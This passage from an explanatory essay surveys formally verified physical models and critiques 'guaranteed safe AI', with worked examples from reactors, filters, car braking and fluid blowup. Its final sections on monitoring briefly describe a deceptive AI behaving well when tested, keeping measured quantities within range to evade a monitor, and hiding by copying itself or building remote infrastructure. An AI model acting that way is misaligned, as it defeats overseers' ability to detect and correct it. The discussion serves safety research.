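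The same approach works for an enzyme that binds a molecule, converts it and releases it. The four equations for this process have no known closed-form solution, and chemists normally simplify them with approximations that fail at some times or concentrations. Without these approximations, KeYmaera X proves that the amount of bound enzyme never exceeds the total amount.

These bounds are loose. With A₀ = 5 moles per litre, B₀ = 0 and k = 0.05 per second, B reaches about 2 moles per litre after ten seconds, but the theorem guarantees only that it stays below 5. Feyzishendi and colleagues acknowledge that numerical methods usually give much tighter limits.

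The bound fails if material flows through the tank. Suppose 5 litres per second enter and leave a 1,000-litre tank, and the incoming liquid contains 10 moles of A per litre. B then approaches 9.1 moles per litre, above the starting total of 5. Feyzishendi and colleagues found no useful conserved quantity for this case, though KeYmaera X could prove some limits when they restricted the parameters to numerical ranges. An inequality might be enough, because the total A + B always moves towards the incoming concentration. The total therefore never exceeds the larger of its starting value and the incoming concentration, which for this tank is 10 moles per litre.

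Other proofs are about where a reaction ends up. *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026) is a Lean development about networks in which, at equilibrium, every reaction runs exactly as fast as its reverse. It proves that such networks have exactly one positive equilibrium for each set of conserved totals and that they converge to it. For example, if the rate constant for A turning into B is twice that for B turning back, a mixture totalling 6 moles per litre should settle at 2 of A and 4 of B. The proof has about 9,300 lines, most of them adapted from an OpenAI formalization, but the main statement and its definitions take up fewer than sixty, so a chemist could check the statement's meaning in an afternoon.

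*Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) had already studied reactions that release heat into an insulated tank. According to Feyzishendi and colleagues, Bohrer had to replace the heat equation with a straight-line approximation and assume a controller that could stop the reaction instantly. Their own model omits temperature. Their bound on B would still hold if the temperature rose, because A + B stays constant even if k changes. But runaway reactions do damage through heat and pressure, so a reactor could satisfy the theorem and still burst.

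### An electronic filter

The work on optics in HOL Light is older than these chemical projects, and by 2015 it covered parts of electromagnetic and geometrical optics. Krippendorf and colleagues describe its aim as verifying properties of physical models used in engineering. In November 2026, Zhang and Pong began similar work on circuits in Lean with *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory*.

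Zhang and Pong's first circuit is a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. It consists of an ideal resistor followed by an ideal capacitor, the only two components so far, and its output is the voltage across the capacitor. They assume that all voltages and currents vary as steady sine waves, which they represent by complex numbers.

Each component has an impedance Z, which relates its voltage to its current by V = IZ. A resistor's impedance is its resistance R. A capacitor's is 1/(jωC), where C is the capacitance, ω is 2π times the frequency and j is the square root of −1. At zero frequency a capacitor should block the current, so its impedance should be infinite. But Lean defines 1/0 as zero, so the formula would make the capacitor a perfect conductor. The output voltage would then be zero, and the filter would wrongly block a constant signal. Zhang and Pong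 avoid this by defining an impedance as either a finite number or an open circuit. For an open circuit, the law is I = 0 instead of V = IZ.

The circuit itself is a structure whose fields require the same current to flow through both components and the two voltages to add up to the input voltage. Kirchhoff's laws for this circuit follow directly from these fields, so they are in effect assumed. With impedances z₁ and z₂, the input voltage is I(z₁ + z₂) and the output is Iz₂, so their ratio is z₂/(z₁ + z₂). Substituting the resistor and capacitor gives

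H = 1/(1 + jωRC).

For R = 1,000 ohms and C = 1 microfarad, ωRC is 1 at 159 hertz. The magnitude of H is then 0.71, so the filter passes 71 per cent of the input voltage. At 1,590 hertz it passes 10 per cent. The Lean proof of the formula covers every non-negative R, C and ω, provided the input voltage is not zero.

Zhang and Pong also prove that the circuit is low-pass, which they define to mean that H approaches 1 as the frequency falls to zero and 0 as it rises without limit. The definition puts no condition on the frequencies in between, as they acknowledge. A circuit that amplified an intermediate frequency a hundredfold would also count as low-pass, though few engineers would accept it as a filter. Zhang and Pong had not yet released their code when the paper appeared, so readers could not run the proofs.

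### Joining one mechanism to another

Engineers build large systems by connecting small ones, but the parts can behave differently once connected. At 159 hertz, one filter passes 71 per cent of the voltage, but two identical filters wired directly together pass only a third, rather than the half obtained by multiplying 71 per cent by itself. The second filter draws current from the first, so the first filter's resistor and capacitor no longer carry the same current. The theorem for a single filter assumes that these currents are equal, and Lean would reject any attempt to apply it here without a proof that they are.

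FormalGen, a project from November 2026, works on a much larger scale, combining 32 published mechanisms into nearly 60,000 chains of physical laws. In Lean, joining two mechanisms means proving that the conclusion of the first supplies what the second requires. For a gas sensor, the first law might give the fraction of a surface covered by gas, the second the electrical resistance of the surface at that coverage, and the third the output voltage of a circuit containing the surface. Lean can check that each quantity has the right type and that each law's stated conditions follow from what came before.

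Testing one chain a day would take more than 160 years, so it makes sense to discard chains whose laws don't fit together before building anything. But Lean can check only the conditions someone has written down. Suppose the first law holds only below −100 °C and the second only above room temperature. If the code includes both conditions, the theorem about the whole chain is vacuous. If it includes neither, the theorem looks useful, but no real device will behave as it predicts. Even when the ranges overlap, simulation or experiment has to establish how large the effect is, whether the resistance depends on coverage in the assumed way, and whether something outside the chain, such as moisture on the sensor, matters more.

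### Ideal parts and measured numbers

Bobbin and colleagues claim only that the BET derivation is correct. When one of the Maryland researchers described the proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate", and Bobbin and colleagues agree. Real surfaces are uneven, and the molecules on them affect one another. The tank and filter models are also idealized, because they assume that the tank is perfectly mixed and that nothing is connected to the filter's output.

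These models all use parameters (K, C, k and the capacitance) whose values come from measurements or a manufacturer's label and cannot be proved. A theorem that holds for every value of a parameter can still allow for some uncertainty in that value. For example, if the filter's capacitance may be 10 per cent above or below its nominal one microfarad, the formula for H implies that the filter passes between 67 and 74 per cent of the voltage at 159 hertz. Zhang and Pong have not yet included such tolerances, but a theorem that did would be more useful to an engineer than one about an exact value.

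The range of validity is harder to handle because it often appears only in the accompanying text. Half of the low-pass theorem describes what happens as frequency increases without limit, but the wires of a real capacitor have some inductance, so its impedance starts to rise again at high enough frequencies. The formula remains correct for the ideal component at all frequencies.

The range in which a result holds can sometimes be part of the theorem. The reactor equations treat concentrations as continuous, which works well for the enormous numbers of molecules in a tank. *Population-Induced Phase Transitions and the Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2019) describes a reaction network whose outcome depends on the number of molecules. Methods that treated the population as continuous, or examined only a reduced set of states, gave the wrong answer. The Isabelle proof covers every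 starting state and makes the population size an explicit assumption. One part applies only below 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) molecules, so anyone using it must first show that the population is small enough.

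## Physical theories as world models for safety proofs

Some AI researchers want conditional proofs for AI systems, like the one about reaction networks. The conditions would describe whatever part of the world the system can affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave these proposals a common definition and the name "guaranteed safe AI".

They start from the limits of testing, which can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. A driverless car might cover a million miles without trouble and then become less safe because other drivers, now used to it, drive more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety-critical AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their approach has three components:

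- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally it produces a proof that others can check, but a bound on the probability of failure also counts.

For a driverless car, the world model might consist of equations of motion and a description of the road, and the specification might be that the car hits nobody. The kernel of a proof assistant could check the proof. The AI that drives the car can remain a black box if the verifier checks each plan before the car carries it out.

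The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but can leave out everything else. If possible, it should allow for too many outcomes rather than too few. It has to handle uncertainty whether or not reliable probabilities are available. People should be able to audit it and monitor whether its assumptions still hold while the system runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's account of causes and effects. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a "sound abstraction" of the fundamental laws of physics. Level 5 requires no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can combine levels, for example with a strong model of its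 machinery and a weaker one of the people around it.

Roughly, a simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if it allows everything the detailed one can do. Suppose a model of a car includes only its position and speed, and allows any deceleration between 2 and 8 m/s² when the brakes are fully on. This model is sound if every possible arrangement of the molecules in the tyres, brakes and road leads to a deceleration in that range. A safety proof about the simple model would then also hold for the detailed one.

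### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning part. In an interview (ARIA, 2025), it explained that Dalrymple had come to expect ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities that part was meant to develop, and to do so soon. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work went to modelling and verification tools instead. Ammann adds that timely international agreement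 on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

The applications have changed too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, rapid progress in frontier AI falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. This weakens the case for a gatekeeper, which offers no protection from a copy of an AI that someone runs without one. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes, though the first-round projects are continuing. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to securing the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann intends to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027.

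Software is easier to start with because a program's surroundings may consist of other programs, which one can know exactly. There is also a precedent in an American military project, where formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by a test team, even on a manned helicopter. Formal modeling of the physical world is less advanced. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority, but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still challenging to construct.

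### A car that stops in time

The difficulties appear even in a very small safety proof. Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when its brakes take hold, and it then decelerates at a rate of at least *a* until it stops. The claim is that it stops within a distance of *v*²/(2*a*).

To prove this, let x be the distance covered so far and u the current speed, and consider x + u²/(2a). The first term grows at rate u, and the second shrinks at u/a times the deceleration. Since the deceleration is at least a, the second term shrinks at least as fast as the first grows, so the sum never increases. The sum starts at v²/(2a) and its second term is never negative, so x never exceeds v²/(2a). The deceleration may vary, provided it does not fall below a.

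Braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car stops within 40 metres. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres. If it begins braking 40 metres from a pedestrian on that road, it will still be moving at 14 m/s (51 km/h) when it reaches them. The theorem remains true, because it applies only to cars that decelerate at 5 m/s² or more.

The assumptions in the formal statement can also contradict each other. A natural version requires that, at all later times, the car never moves backwards and slows by at least 5 m/s². No motion satisfies both conditions, because after four seconds the speed would have to fall below zero. The theorem would then be vacuous, and Lean would accept a proof that the car stops within a metre. To avoid this, the braking condition has to end when the car stops.

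### From Newton's law to a wet street

In a safety proof about a car, formalized physics can supply the general law, and the proof assistant can check every calculation that follows from it. Facts about the particular car, the road and the people nearby have to come from elsewhere.

The general law here is Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). Physlib includes classical mechanics, and existing formal work on differential equations and control theory covers much of the mathematics. But Newton's law does not determine how hard a tyre can grip. On a level road, a deceleration of 5 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.51. Engineers measure the friction coefficient of a tyre on a road because they cannot derive it from first principles.

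Next, someone has to describe the particular car. If half a second passes between detecting an obstacle and braking, the car travels another 10 metres. A 5 per cent downhill slope reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s² and lengthens the braking distance from 40 metres to 44. A proof assistant can derive such consequences, as it does for reactors and electronic filters, but it can't detect that someone left out the slope.

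The car also has to recognize the obstacle, and recognition is much harder to describe formally. *The Singapore Consensus* points out that a physicist can typically write a program to steer a rocket, but not one for the image processing they use to recognize their own mother. Even a perfect proof about braking may therefore depend on a neural network to detect the pedestrian.

Measured parameters have errors. If a measured speed of 20 m/s may be off by 0.5 m/s and a measured deceleration of 5 m/s² by 0.5 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance is 20.5²/(2 × 4.5), or about 47 metres. Lean can check this bound for every pair of values in the stated ranges. The ranges depend on instruments, calibration and how recently someone tested the brakes.

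A proof can handle disturbances such as rain, gravel and worn tyres in the same way if they stay within known limits. Ice is a problem because the limits must be much wider to include it. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², the stopping distance is 200 metres.

People are even harder to model, since physics puts few useful limits on what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling them nondeterministically, by specifying a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and proving safety for all of them. Suppose pedestrians can move at up to 3 m/s in any direction. A car at 20 m/s takes four seconds to stop, and in that time someone 12 metres to the side could reach its path. A car that had to be safe against everyone within that distance could hardly drive along a street with a pavement. At 5 m/s it stops in one second, during which a pedestrian can cover 3 metres, so the proof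 becomes useful only at about the speed of a bicycle.

### When trusted equations lose their solutions

Even the general law can require an easily overlooked assumption that a solution exists for the whole time interval. For example, if a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Any theorem that begins "let x satisfy this equation until t = 2" is vacuous because no such x exists.

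Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations for the air around a wing, the weather and the flow of blood. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity and f an outside force per unit mass. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, so the equation is Newton's second law again. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must remain smooth.

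In September 2026, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proved that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force can make the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit in a finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

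The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, speeds up and stretches into an ever thinner column. Whenever the time remaining falls by a factor of 100, the core's radius shrinks tenfold and its main speeds rise slightly more than tenfold. The core's volume shrinks almost a thousandfold, so its energy falls even as the fluid in it accelerates.

One can make any incompressible flow satisfy the equations by defining the force f as whatever is left over. The hard part is keeping this force smooth while the speed becomes infinite. Without a correction, the force in OpenAI's vortex would grow without limit in the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside. The proof therefore adds small oscillating pulses in this ring. They draw energy from the flow and transport momentum in a way that cancels the growing part of the force.

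The official prize problem allows an outside force, which Howlett calls a "controversial loophole" in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster removed the need for this force, with heavy use of AI and another proof in Lean. Tao (2026) outlines their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They calculated an approximate flow that repeats its pattern on ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup without an outside force for the Euler equations, which omit viscosity.

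No real fluid will reach infinite speed, because the equations stop describing the fluid before their solution stops being smooth. They treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules. Leaving out constant factors, the core of OpenAI's vortex in water would be about a nanometre wide, or a few molecules across, a trillionth of a second before the singularity. Its speed would be around 1,000 m/s, close to the speed of sound in water, so the assumption that water is incompressible would also be failing.

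Engineers therefore expect little to change. In Kovac's *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Florian Schaefer of New York University says the equations were always an approximation with "a certain regime of validity". A few days before the September announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that even a proof of blowup would not radically change how people model weather or climate.

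Formal proofs are more vulnerable, because a single exception, however contrived, makes a universal claim false. In August 2026 someone could have assumed in Lean that a smooth force acting on a smooth flow always leaves it smooth, and nobody could have refuted this. A month later OpenAI's theorem contradicted it. Any theorem with this assumption as a hypothesis is therefore vacuous, and adding the assumption as an axiom would make every statement provable.

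A safer hypothesis is that this particular flow stays smooth until a given time. Mathematicians can prove this for short enough times, and for flows that are slow enough compared with the viscosity. Other results do not need smoothness. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that generalized solutions exist for all time and obey a bound on their total energy. His theorem could support a safety specification about total energy, but not one about the highest speed at any point.

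For an aircraft, turbulence is probably a much bigger obstacle than the lack of a smoothness theorem. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specializes in turbulence, told Kovac that building and testing physical prototypes takes roughly half the time and cost of developing a new airplane, because the software is not good enough to replace them. A world model for a drone in gusty air would have the same weakness even if every flow stayed smooth.

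### Does the proof apply to this machine?

The general objection to this approach is that proofs are about symbols, not machines. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs. But Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave the other 80 per cent, including all the physical risks of landing.

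Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because an engineer who reads "deceleration at least 5 m/s²" in a theorem has a reason to test the brakes in the rain, although stating the assumption does not make it more likely to be true.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI can cause harm with one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might choose. The AI's predictions could also come from a network that no human can interpret, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

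Steve Omohundro, who had proposed a more ambitious version of the programme with Max Tegmark, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Omohundro argued that the Standard Model and general relativity already give physicists a complete formal understanding of the laws behind everyday experience. These theories hold up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. Another commenter objected that knowing the lowest-level laws is not enough to understand higher-level behaviour. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen ice, could not work out in practice how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on measurements to choose different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors.

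A third participant thought that each step from quantum fields up to engineering loses accuracy in a known way, so one could always check with a better calculation. Both sides may be right, since one is describing what the laws determine and the other what people can calculate. What people can calculate matters more for a level 4 world model, because the proof needs a bound on the error of every approximation. A measurement of tyre friction does not provide such a bound for roads nobody has tested.

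Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes. It might have a defective transistor or a hidden back door. Ammann accepts that this is an open problem. It looks manageable for a narrow machine, because manufacturers and regulators already inspect safety-critical parts. It is much harder for an AI used over the internet, since the user sees only its answers.

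Dickson also expected AI help to come too late. Omohundro predicted AI provers with the ability of a human PhD by 2026, and the Navier–Stokes proofs have more than confirmed this. Finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle. However, Dickson considered modelling and specification the hardest problems, and Ammann now makes the related point that trust depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce.

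### Conservative models and error rates

A proof does not need exact knowledge of the world if it covers a large enough set of possibilities. This partly answers another of Dickson's objections, that nobody can measure the initial state of the world in enough detail. Dickson points out that mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, but the braking proof needs only an upper limit on speed and a lower limit on deceleration.

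To guarantee a stop within 40 metres even on ice, the car would have to drive at no more than 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) all year, even when the road is dry. A warehouse robot or a train on its own track can often work within such margins, and for these machines conservative models seem the best available option.

For an AI acting in the open world, the margins may rule out every action. Suppose a chatbot must be safe for every possible behaviour of its users. Some conceivable user could respond to any message, even a cake recipe, by hurting someone. Ammann suggests measuring harm against what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but a worst-case user might hurt someone only if given the recipe. A useful chatbot would therefore require someone to exclude such users from the model, and physics gives no basis for deciding which users to exclude.

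Probabilities can make the guarantee less strict. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose there is one step per second and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then 92 per cent for a day but practically zero for a year. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year would need a far more accurate model, with ε at about 3 in 10 billion. The formula assumes no recovery from errors, so the real risk may be much lower.

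Someone also has to establish ε, which is laborious but possible for brakes. About three million stops without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they fail less than once in a million stops, provided the tests resemble real use. An AI in the open world has no comparable set of trials, because its own actions create new situations. It may also pick the actions that look best according to the model, and some of those will look good only because the model is wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary actions would then be too low.

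### Narrower questions

Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds estimates in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

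One reader of Dickson's essay replied that the more realistic proposal is a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Given a list of forbidden sequences, this is mainly a question about the machine's software and hardware. The proposal works well for a narrow machine, but it would not stop the machine from making a new pathogen that is not on the list, which is the case that worries people most about advanced AI.

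Omohundro's broader reply is to design systems so that people can verify them, much as programmers can write programs that provably halt. This also applies to a newer objection. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases. Designers who control the whole system can avoid the hard cases, but they have less choice with a large neural network that already exists.

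Omohundro suggests that if an untrusted AI had to supply a safety proof with every design, a trusted checker could accept the safe ones. This works well for a property of the design itself, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. A commenter doubted that it could work for proving that a design won't harm anything else. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every such server, and the commenter expected biology to be far harder than software.

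Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted in this way would not be competitive with generally capable AI. ARIA's experience with the gatekeeper gives some support to that view. Narrow proofs can protect what people build with AI, but they don't limit a general system that someone else runs.

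### Monitoring the assumptions

The remaining reply is to accept that an assumption may fail and try to detect the failure in time. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a main controller runs the system, a monitor compares observations with the mathematical model, and a backup controller can take over. The proof covers all three together, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

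The car's monitor has to detect the wet road before an emergency. If it measures the poor grip only once the car is braking hard, the stopping distance is still 80 metres. It could instead estimate the grip from gentle braking or a rain sensor and reduce the speed to 14 m/s, at which the car can stop within 40 metres even at 2.5 m/s². The car needs 40 metres to slow down from 20 m/s, and the original guarantee doesn't hold until it has done so. A full proof would have to include the monitor's reaction time and a limit on how suddenly the road can change.

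This is a strong answer for a machine that has a safe state and enough time to reach it. A car can usually stop, and a chemical plant can often shut down. A drone over a crowd has fewer options, so its designers would need to prove that a safe landing place is always within range.

An AI acting in the open world may have no such state. Switching it off does not recall the messages it has sent or the programs it has copied to other computers. The monitor also needs a criterion for detecting violations, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system may recognize when it is being tested and behave well. A capable system might similarly evade a monitor by keeping every measured quantity within the expected range.

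A monitor also cannot observe an AI that runs somewhere else. One commenter imagined such a system building its own infrastructure underground or in space. Omohundro called the problem of an AI hiding itself "potentially huge" and proposed treaties backed by networks of tamper-proof sensors, while admitting to not yet understanding the dynamics very well.
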